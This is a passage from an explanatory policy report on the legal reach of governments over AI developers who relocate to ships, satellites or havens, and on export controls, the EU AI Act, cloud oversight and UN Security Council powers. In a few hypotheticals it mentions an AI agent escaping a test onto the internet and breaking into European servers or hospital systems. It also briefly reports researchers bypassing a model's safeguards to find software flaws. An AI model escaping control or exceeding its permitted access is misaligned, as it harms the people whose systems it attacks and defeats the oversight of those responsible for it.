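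Britain passed its own law, the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which took effect at midnight on August 14. The act made it an offence for any British subject to work for, advertise on or assist a pirate station, according to The National Archives. Most of the stations closed before midnight, and the navy did not board any ships that day. Separate orders extended the act to Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man, which could otherwise have become supply bases. The BBC created Radio 1, a legal alternative for listeners, partly in response to the pirates, according to Ship Technology's *Pirate radio*.

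Radio Caroline stayed on the air by getting its supplies from the Netherlands, which had not yet passed such a law. In March 1968 a Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them away because Caroline had not paid its bills. *Broadcasting From The High Seas* (Harris, 1977) describes how Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands legislated one after another. The Dutch law came only in 1974. The European agreement also spread slowly. It entered into force in October 1967, more than two years after the first signatures, and Germany did not ratify it until 1970 or Greece until 1979, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Radio Caroline returned several times and finally stopped broadcasting from the sea in 1990.

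In 1982, the Convention on the Law of the Sea gave governments a more direct power. Under Article 109, five kinds of state may prosecute an unauthorised broadcaster on the high seas:

- the ship's flag state
- the state that registered the installation, if the station isn't on a ship
- the state of which the broadcaster is a citizen
- any state where people can receive the broadcasts
- any state where the broadcasts interfere with authorised radio communication

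Any of these states may also arrest the broadcaster at sea and seize the equipment. British law now forbids broadcasting to the United Kingdom from much of the North Sea, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice to mariners *MGN 366* (2008). Anyone who carries supplies to an offshore station risks two years in prison, an unlimited fine and the loss of their vessel.

### Could a similar rule cover AI?

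Governments could copy the ban on supplies without new powers over the high seas, by making it a crime to provide an unlicensed offshore data centre with chips, fuel, satellite links or repairs. A pirate station could get food and diesel from almost any port, so one uncooperative country was enough to keep it going. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer places, so a ban on supplying them could work with only a few countries taking part.

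A ban on supplies works best against an activity that has to continue, such as a pirate radio station's broadcasts, which stop when the station runs out of diesel. A trained model would still exist after the ship's supplies ran out, so governments would have to act before the end of the training run, which might take six months or less.

An AI version of Article 109 would be harder to write and enforce. The article covers only broadcasts "contrary to international regulations", and AI has no equivalent regulations. Governments would first have to agree on which training runs to prohibit, and then find them. A radio station has to transmit to reach its listeners, so anyone with a receiver could gather evidence against it, but a ship can train a model without transmitting anything. Navies might therefore lack reasonable grounds for boarding it.

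Governments would also have to decide which states could act. Article 109 gives jurisdiction to any state that receives the broadcasts, and the closest equivalent for AI would be any state that the model might harm. For a catastrophic risk, that could mean every state. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let every navy board their companies' ships.

A more modest solution is for flag states to consent to boardings in advance. Article 110 allows boardings that states have authorised by treaty, and Panama and Liberia have agreed procedures with the United States for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If the largest registers made similar agreements about data-centre ships, developers would have to look for smaller registers, whose governments may be easier to pressure.

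### Computers in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in outer space. Two of its articles determine who is in charge of a satellite.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for everything their companies do in space. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. That state is much like a ship's flag state, but its duty is broader because it must supervise private activities in general.

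Vishal Sharma warns in Jurist's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) of "Legal Ghost Ships" that no court or regulator can reach. He is right that no inspector could board a satellite. The treaty lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon but gives them no such right for satellites in orbit. But a court doesn't need to seize a satellite if it can order the people who operate it from the ground to switch it off or hand over data. American authorities can do this when an American company runs an American-registered satellite. Other countries would need American help or have to act against the company's business on their own soil, as they do when an American company's servers are in Texas.

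The real gaps in space law are narrower. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives supervision to the "appropriate" state without defining the word, not to the "Launching State", as Sharma writes. A company could try to set itself up in a country with lax space laws, but it would still need a rocket. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by objects launched from its territory, so launching states have reason to look closely at what they launch. That liability covers damage from a falling satellite, but it is doubtful that it also covers a cyberattack by a model running on the satellite.

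In early 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million solar-powered computing satellites. The application is only an early step towards a working data centre, and the early tests were tiny. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip, which it used to train a very small language model. A training run on the scale of 2025 would need about 50,000 H100s. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

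A satellite can lose heat only by radiation, because there is no air or water in space to carry it away. Sharma's description of the vacuum of space as an "infinite cryogenic sink" is therefore misleading. A panel at 47°C radiates about 1 kilowatt per square metre from its two sides together, so a 40-megawatt cluster, the size that a 2025-scale run needs on the ground, would need about 40,000 square metres of radiators. It would also need roughly 130,000 square metres of solar panels. Engineers may be able to spread this equipment over many satellites, but other governments would see the launches and could track the satellites afterwards.

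### What an offshore developer still needs from land

A developer that leaves a country's territory still depends on its suppliers there. Flying a Panamanian flag doesn't exempt a ship's owner from American export controls on chips. Anyone who could get 50,000 advanced chips could install them in a building for less than it would cost to put them on a ship.

Power would be a constant problem on a ship. Generators that turned half of their fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 160 tonnes of diesel a day to run a 40-megawatt cluster, or 29,000 tonnes over a six-month training run. Tankers would have to deliver the fuel, and their owners, insurers and home ports would all be under some government's jurisdiction. Wind or wave power would reduce the need for deliveries, but the ship would need the coastal state's permission to produce it within 200 nautical miles of a coast.

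Communications would be less of an obstacle. Any state may lay a cable across the continental shelf, but the country where the cable comes ashore can set conditions. A ship wouldn't need a cable for training, because it could load the data before it left, much as Chinese engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia in their suitcases. A finished model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about six hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second satellite link. Serving millions of users from the ship would require much faster and more reliable connections.

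Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would be interrupted about once an hour. Most of Meta's failures involved hardware, so a ship would need spare parts and technicians, and a satellite would have to keep running without the failed parts.

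Staff working at sea, in orbit or on a self-declared territory are still citizens of some country, and many countries can prosecute their citizens for what they do abroad. A cloud provider at sea would also need paying customers, whose governments could forbid them to buy from it. A group that only wanted to publish a model's weights wouldn't need customers, so governments would have to stop it through its supply of chips or fuel, or through its crew.

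## How far can one country's rules reach developers abroad?

Suppose an American AI company closes its office in California and reopens as a new company in a small haven with no AI law. A third of its researchers are American citizens. It rents chips in a local data centre that an American cloud provider runs, and sells access to its model in Europe. The company has left California's safety law behind but still depends on people, chips and customers that other governments can reach.

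### Legal grounds for acting abroad

International law lets states make many rules about conduct outside their borders. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after he landed in Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that international law did not forbid the prosecution, although later treaties changed the rule for collisions. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

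Governments usually justify a rule about conduct abroad by citing a recognised connection to that conduct. Richardson and colleagues discuss three such connections: territory, nationality and the protection of the state.

The haven has the clearest territorial claim, because the company works there. But a country can also claim territorial jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, as American courts have done with foreign cartels since 1945. If the company's model broke into German hospitals' computer systems, Germany could prosecute the people responsible. Its claim would be weaker before any harm occurred, because states accept jurisdiction over a risk much less readily than over damage. Germany could argue that a reckless training run endangers its people, but almost every other country could make the same argument.

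Rules based on nationality can apply earlier, when a model is being trained. The United States could forbid its citizens to join an unlicensed training run anywhere in the world, and prosecute violators who came home. It would have more trouble regulating the company itself, which is legally a national of the haven, unless an American parent company still owned it. The company could also replace its American researchers over time.

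The protective ground covers foreigners who threaten a state's security or basic functions from abroad, for example by spying or counterfeiting its currency. It would cover a developer that built a cyberweapon to use against that state. A government would be stretching this ground if it used it against a developer whose carelessness put everyone at risk, because that developer would not be targeting the state.

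Several states can therefore have a valid claim over the same company. Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim gives a state control only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates or the governments involved have an agreement.

### Selling into the European Union

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the act, wherever the company is located. The act covers providers who supply a model "whether for payment or free of charge".

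The act reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that developers build around models. It applies to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. *Recital 22* of the act explains why with an example. A European company could send data to a contractor abroad, who would process it with a high-risk AI system and return only the result. Without the rule on output, the two could avoid the act even though the result affected people in Europe.

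Article 2 requires only that someone uses the output in the EU, whereas the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. The difference would matter if an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a European server, since nobody would have intended its output for Europe.

*Article 54* requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The developer must give the representative a written mandate, which the representative must show to the Commission's AI Office on request. The representative checks and keeps the required documents and deals with the authorities. It may be a small firm that holds none of the developer's money, so the Commission gains a contact in the EU but not necessarily any assets it could seize.

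The duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including *Article 93*, have applied only since August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents under *Article 91* and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures that reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

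Under the Commission's text of *Article 101*, the largest fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An established company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million, which is a serious threat. A well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling could be fined at most €15 million, a modest expense equal to about 1 percent of the cost of a cluster for a 2025-scale training run.

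The Commission also needs the staff to use these powers. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer note in *Global AI Governance* that weak enforcement against large technology companies long undermined the EU's data protection law. They compare planned funding of €46.5 million for the AI Office with €116 million for the British AI Safety Institute, now called AISI, which tests models but doesn't have to supervise a whole market.

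### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that a company will apply an EU rule everywhere if it needs European customers and can't cheaply make a separate version for them. Other governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own exporters already follow it. Lancieri and colleagues gave Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C sockets as an example of the effect. The switch cost Apple less than making a separate phone for Europe.

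How far an AI rule reaches abroad depends on which part of the product it affects. A developer that has spent more than a billion dollars on a model won't train a second one for Europe. If the EU requires it to test the model for dangerous capabilities and fix what it finds, users elsewhere benefit too. But the developer can easily change its privacy notices, age checks or launch dates for one region. The case for a Brussels effect in AI is therefore strongest for the rules on severe risks.

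The evidence that EU rules influence developers abroad is mixed. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must assess the severe risks of models they sell worldwide. However, several of them had published safety policies before the act required anything, so it's hard to tell how much the EU changed their behaviour.

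South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in some ways. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But Apple, Google and Meta delayed or withheld AI products in Europe instead of adapting them everywhere. These cases involved privacy or competition law, where treating Europe separately costs companies little, so they don't refute the argument about safety tests. They do show that the EU, even with its large market, can't count on companies to apply its rules elsewhere.

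Smaller countries have even less influence over foreign developers. Hacker and colleagues call the few states that can enforce their rules abroad "regulatory oligarchs". They advise the rest to regulate the local businesses that use AI models, which requires no foreign cooperation. For example, a country could forbid its banks and hospitals to use a model that nobody had independently tested. Hacker and colleagues also suggest that countries work together in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. The EU's act gives such standards some force, because it presumes that companies following certain recognised standards comply with the law. Either method could make an untested model harder to sell, but wouldn't affect a developer with no plans to sell it.

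### Controlling the chips

A company that sells nothing still needs chips to develop AI. In every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips, an American company had designed them.

Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave the United States. The foreign direct product rule also covers some goods made entirely abroad. If a foreign factory makes a listed product with certain American technology or software, or with essential equipment derived from them, the product may need an American licence before anyone sends it to a listed country or buyer. This applies even if the seller isn't American and the product never enters the United States.

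In 2020 the United States extended this rule to more chips made for Huawei. TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on American machines and software, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 the government applied the rule to advanced AI chips and supercomputers bound for China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were delivered to another country.

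The United States could treat a haven the same way. It could refuse licences for advanced chips sent there, or put the developer on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending controlled goods to listed foreign buyers without a licence. TSMC had good reason to comply in 2020, because it needed American equipment more than one customer.

But enough chips leak through these controls to supply a frontier developer. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip matched a design TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled chips in China is far larger, with a median equivalent to 660,000 H100s. A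 training run on the scale of 2025 would need less than 8 percent of that number.

The Chinese companies that trained models in Malaysia could rent chips, so they didn't need smuggled ones. Controls on who may own chips do little unless they also cover who may use them.

American policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips in most countries. It would also have covered the weights of the most capable closed models, including some trained abroad on such chips. Days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, though it kept stricter limits on newer chips. These controls were designed largely for the rivalry with China,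 and a government that relaxes them for trade reasons also gives up some of its influence over AI safety.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict access to a finished model. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

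On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official told Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

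The order could cover people inside the United States because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

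On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to share information about misuse quickly. Bove (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". OpenAI had also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

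A government can thus cut off a model worldwide within hours if the developer is in its own country and keeps the weights on computers the developer controls. The government could not have counted on the company in the haven to obey this order, and would have had to act through the company's American staff, its chips or its cloud provider.

The order also restricted who could use the models, but did not forbid Anthropic's American employees from developing them further. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair, transparent procedure based on technical evidence. Foreign governments have another objection, because they had no say in a decision that cut off their citizens and companies.

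### Control through cloud companies

The data centre in the haven is on foreign soil, but the United States can give orders to the American company that runs it. The American government already does this for data. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force there. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. Chinese law makes similar demands on Chinese companies.

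Richardson and colleagues used their catalogue of data centres abroad to estimate how much computing power the United States could reach this way. They had used an AI tool to search for projects in 193 countries, then checked the results by hand. The projects they found totalled $360 billion in investment. American companies operated 48 percent of this and Chinese companies only 5 percent, though the data on China are poor.

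Another research firm estimated that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity was in the United States. Richardson and colleagues counted 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent as also within American legal reach, for a total of about 76 percent. For AI data centres, where American companies operated 56 percent of the foreign investment, the total was 80 percent.

These estimates use money as a measure of computing power and include data centres not yet built. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips lead to a similar result. If 72 percent of the compute is in the United States, 10 percent is in China, and American companies operate 56 percent of the rest, the American share is about 82 percent. An agreement between the United States and China on cloud providers could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, even if many host countries did not join.

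*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments could ask cloud providers to check who is renting large numbers of chips, record how much each customer uses and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already have similar duties to identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments.

Providers could do much of this without reading a customer's code. They know from their billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they can estimate how much compute the customer has used. Heim and colleagues think that providers could also use technical data to distinguish a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model. But providers could not see what data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran unless the customer gave them access.

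A developer could hide a large run by dividing it among several providers under different names, so the providers or a regulator would have to combine their records to detect this. Many of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or partner closely with companies that do, so Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own computers as well.

The United States began to introduce such duties under President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to American customers, since a dangerous training run can also take place at home.

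They also warn that developers may move to providers in less strict countries unless many governments adopt the same rules. However, a developer that left an American cloud would still need someone else to supply the chips, so export controls and duties on cloud providers support each other.

### What remains out of reach

The AI Act leaves a large gap before a model reaches the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, and the 2026 amendments kept this exclusion. A company that used an AI system internally in the EU could still come under the act, but it could use the same system internally in California or the haven without coming under it. OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen into this gap.

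The act covers "testing in real world conditions" before a system is sold. A lawyer might argue that an AI agent's escape onto the internet turns a laboratory experiment into such a test, but the phrase appears to mean planned trials. Governments that want to regulate models used only internally need to reach the developer through its staff, chips or cloud provider, or persuade the country where it works to intervene.

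Fines are also difficult to enforce against a company with nothing to lose in the country that imposes them. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service that it sells to police forces. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview maintained that European law didn't apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU, and the regulators had little to seize. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in 2024, it said it was also investigating whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Directors are easier to put pressure on than the company because they may want to visit Europe.

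Other companies may avoid a rule by changing their product so that it falls outside the legal definition. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues suggest that AI companies could similarly have a person approve a system's advice, then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough for the AI Act to cover. This might help the seller of a hiring tool, but it would help a frontier developer less, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on the range of tasks the model can do.

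A frontier developer could instead keep out of Europe and let another company build a product on its model and sell it there. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the model in takes on the duties for it. The Commission can then fine a company within its reach, but that company may know little about how the developer trained the model and may be unable to change it.

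Other governments can also resist. Since 1996, the EU has had a law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. It extended the law in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. China passed a law against foreign sanctions in 2021, and in October 2025 it announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chip factories and many other industries need. China suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

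American control over chips and cloud services may weaken if other countries look for alternatives. Richardson and colleagues expect some countries to replace American technology or reorganise their supply chains over time. Austria proposed bringing Anthropic to Europe after the United States showed that it could cut off its allies overnight. Replacing American chips would take a long time, but other governments have more reason to try each time the United States uses this power.

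## What can the United Nations decide and enforce?

Every member state has a vote in the United Nations, whereas other governments had none when the United States cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The UN Security Council can give orders that all 193 members must obey, but the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, lets any of five states block such an order. Two of the five are the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers work.

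### What the General Assembly can do

Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly under Article 18 of the Charter, and none has a veto. Recommendations on peace and security, like other "important questions", need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. That would be 129 votes if all 193 members voted for or against.

Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow the General Assembly to discuss almost any international problem and make recommendations, which governments may ignore. Its decisions do have legal force within the UN, such as when it sets each member's share of the budget or creates new UN bodies. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer a threat to peace to the Security Council if it calls for action.

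In March 2022, 141 states voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw its troops from Ukraine, and five voted against, but Russia kept fighting. If 141 states demanded that an American company stop a training run, the United States would be just as free to refuse.

The Assembly can also put a legal question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 2023, at Vanuatu's initiative, the Assembly asked what international law requires states to do about climate change. The court answered in July 2025 that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, partly by regulating private companies. The Assembly could ask a similar question about AI developers, and no state could veto the request. The answer would not be binding, but a country that suffered damage could cite it against the developer's home state.

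The International Court of Justice can issue a binding judgment only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The winning state may then need the Security Council to enforce the judgment. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### What the Security Council can order

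The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against them, but not by abstaining. Seven elected members can also block a decision by withholding their votes, since that leaves only eight.

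Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII describes how the Council can use this power. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures, such as suspending a training run while experts examine it. It can then impose sanctions under Article 41, including a halt to trade and communications. If sanctions are inadequate, Article 42 allows military force.

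The Charter doesn't define a "threat to the peace", which leaves the Security Council a lot of freedom to decide what counts as one. In 2014 the Council applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, although no army or armed group had caused it. An AI project could also qualify if enough members believed it was dangerous.

### Two votes on a dangerous developer

Suppose a developer in a small haven is preparing a training run that most governments consider reckless. A draft resolution under Chapter VII orders the haven to stop the run and forbids every state to supply it with chips. Nine members vote for it. The other six, including China and Russia, dislike interference in a country's internal affairs but have no reason to protect this haven, so they abstain. The resolution passes, and the haven has a legal duty to obey even if it never signed a treaty on AI.

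If the developer were in California, the United States could veto the same order even if the other fourteen members of the Security Council voted for it. China could do the same for a developer in Shanghai.

| | Haven without a patron | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 9 | 14 |
| Against | 0 | 1 (the United States) |
| Abstaining | 6, including China and Russia | 0 |
| Result | Adopted | Vetoed |

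On September 18, 2025, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, which the other fourteen members supported. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, so if the United States vetoed a resolution about an American AI developer, it would at least face public questions about that developer.

A real haven, unlike the one in the first vote, might have a patron among the five permanent members. A small state with enough chips to train a frontier model will probably have got them through American or Chinese companies. Abu Dhabi's new data centre is for OpenAI, and Chinese companies have trained models in Malaysia, so either host could ask a permanent member for help. A permanent member may also object on principle. In 2007 China and Russia vetoed a resolution on Myanmar because they considered the country's political situation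 an internal matter.

### Why a permanent member may vote in its own case

The Charter contains a weak version of the rule that judges normally cannot hear cases against themselves. Article 27 says that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. If Australia brought the Medicare breach to the Council as a dispute with the United States, the United States should abstain from any vote to recommend a way of settling it. Permanent members have seldom followed this rule in recent decades.

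The duty doesn't extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can give orders and impose sanctions. The great powers insisted on this when they negotiated the Charter. They expected to supply most of the troops for any enforcement, and they would not let other states outvote them and make them fight or submit to force. Smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, but the great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto.

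The veto also had a practical reason, since enforcing an order against a great power could mean a world war. That is still true of a dispute over AI, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Without a veto, the Security Council could lawfully order the United States to close a laboratory, but the other members would still have no safe way to make it obey.

States can amend the UN Charter under Article 108 if two thirds of all members adopt the change in the General Assembly and two thirds ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States and China would therefore both have to ratify any amendment that abolished the veto or suspended it for AI, even though it would weaken their own protection. The Council's only enlargement, from eleven members to fifteen, took effect in 1965 and did not change the veto.

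Permanent members can, however, agree in advance to give up their veto on a narrow subject. In 2015 the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear agreement. The sanctions would return automatically if a party to the agreement complained of serious violations and the Council did not vote within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that decision, but none could use a veto to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China called the step legally void. An AI agreement could include a similar procedure, but the United States and China would have to accept it first, and either could still refuse to cooperate when it was used.

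### Who carries out the Council's orders?

The UN has no army. Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for members to place troops at the Security Council's disposal through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. The Council authorises willing governments to use force instead. Sanctions likewise depend on national customs officers, banks and courts.

North Korea has shown that a determined state can withstand Security Council sanctions. The Council first imposed them after the country's nuclear test in October 2006, and North Korea has carried out five more tests since. A panel of experts helped the Council monitor violations until 2024, when Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. A permanent member can thus vote for sanctions against a country and still protect it years later by ending the monitoring.

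A Council embargo on chips for an AI haven would probably work better, because so few companies make the best ones. But most of its effect would come from American export controls, which don't need a UN vote. The embargo would add a legal duty for everyone else, including Chinese suppliers and the countries smugglers ship through. The Council could also authorise navies to board a data-centre ship that its flag state would not stop. In 2016 it authorised navies off Libya to inspect ships suspected of breaking an arms embargo, after making a good-faith effort to get the flag state's consent.

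### Resolution 1540: an order to write laws

Sanctions deal with one country at a time, usually after it has caused alarm. The Security Council has also ordered all countries to pass laws restricting private actors. The nearest precedent for AI is resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII on April 28, 2004.

Two months earlier, the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling weapons technology abroad. His network used private dealers and factories in several countries. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bind states, and many governments had never made it a crime for a private person to help build such weapons. Resolution 1540 required every state to:

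- refuse all support to non-state actors that try to obtain these weapons or the means to deliver them
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, and forbid others to help or finance such attempts
- keep track of related materials, guard them, and control their export and their passage across borders
- report to a committee of the Council within six months on what it had done

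Many governments missed the deadline. In April 2006, 62 of the 191 member states at the time had still not sent a first report. Ten years later the number was down to 17, many of them in Africa. States have passed many new laws since 2004, but the committee's reviews have continued to find gaps, especially in controls on biological materials. Like computers, these materials are harder to track than uranium because thousands of ordinary laboratories use them.

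The committee keeps a record of each state's laws and connects governments that need help with those that offer it. It has no inspectors to check whether the laws work in practice, and the Council has not imposed sanctions on anyone just for falling short of the resolution. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032, which suggests members find it useful and don't expect the work to be finished soon.

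Several governments objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. It had first issued a general order of this kind in resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. India argued in 2004 that such orders upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member, had similar doubts but voted for resolution 1540. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, and states can take part in the negotiations, but resolution 1540 bound 191 states after a vote by fifteen, and it has no expiry date. Only the permanent members can veto a general rule that would be inconvenient for them.

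Supporters replied that a treaty would have taken years while smugglers kept trading, and that all members had accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN. The resolution also left each state to write its own laws. These arguments are reasonable for an urgent gap that almost every government wants to close, but weaker where governments disagree about whether the danger exists.

### Could the Council issue a similar order on AI?

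An AI version of Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, might require every state to license large training runs, make developers secure their model weights, and control the resale of advanced chips. It would bind havens that ignored a treaty and oblige their governments to act before any developer arrived. But the Council would face several difficulties it didn't face in 2004.

Resolution 1540 could rely on decades of agreement that private groups should not have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but no comparable agreement exists on which AI models are too dangerous to build. Resolution 1540 also defines non-state actors as people and organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI resolution used the same definition, a haven state could license its developer and claim that the resolution no longer applied. An AI resolution would therefore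 need to set minimum conditions for such licences.

The permanent members also had little to lose in 2004, since none of them wanted private companies to own nuclear weapons. The most advanced AI developers, however, are companies that the United States and China want to succeed. The United States might accept an order that mainly affected other countries, but China could veto it as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

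Even a statement without legal force can be contentious. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes reportedly tense talks in September 2026 over new wording on technology in a Council statement about terrorism. Speed also matters more for AI than it did for nuclear smuggling. Two years after resolution 1540, almost a third of states had not sent a report. In the same length of time, the compute needed for a given AI capability might fall by a factor of between 9 and more than 100.

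### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly has concentrated on evidence and discussion, which it can pursue without the Security Council. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the Assembly's current work to the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which all members promised to cooperate more on AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

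The Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write an annual report, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them but has no veto in the Assembly.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss AI policy. Stokel-Walker reports that the first, held in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented its first report there, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Governments can use these meetings to find out where they agree, but the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The Panel also cannot demand access to laboratories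 or company documents.

These limits will be hard to change quickly. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to review them and perhaps give them "more teeth" comes in 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, any member can propose a resolution in the Assembly. The United States proposed the first one on AI in 2024, and China proposed another the same year.

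### The Council meeting of September 23

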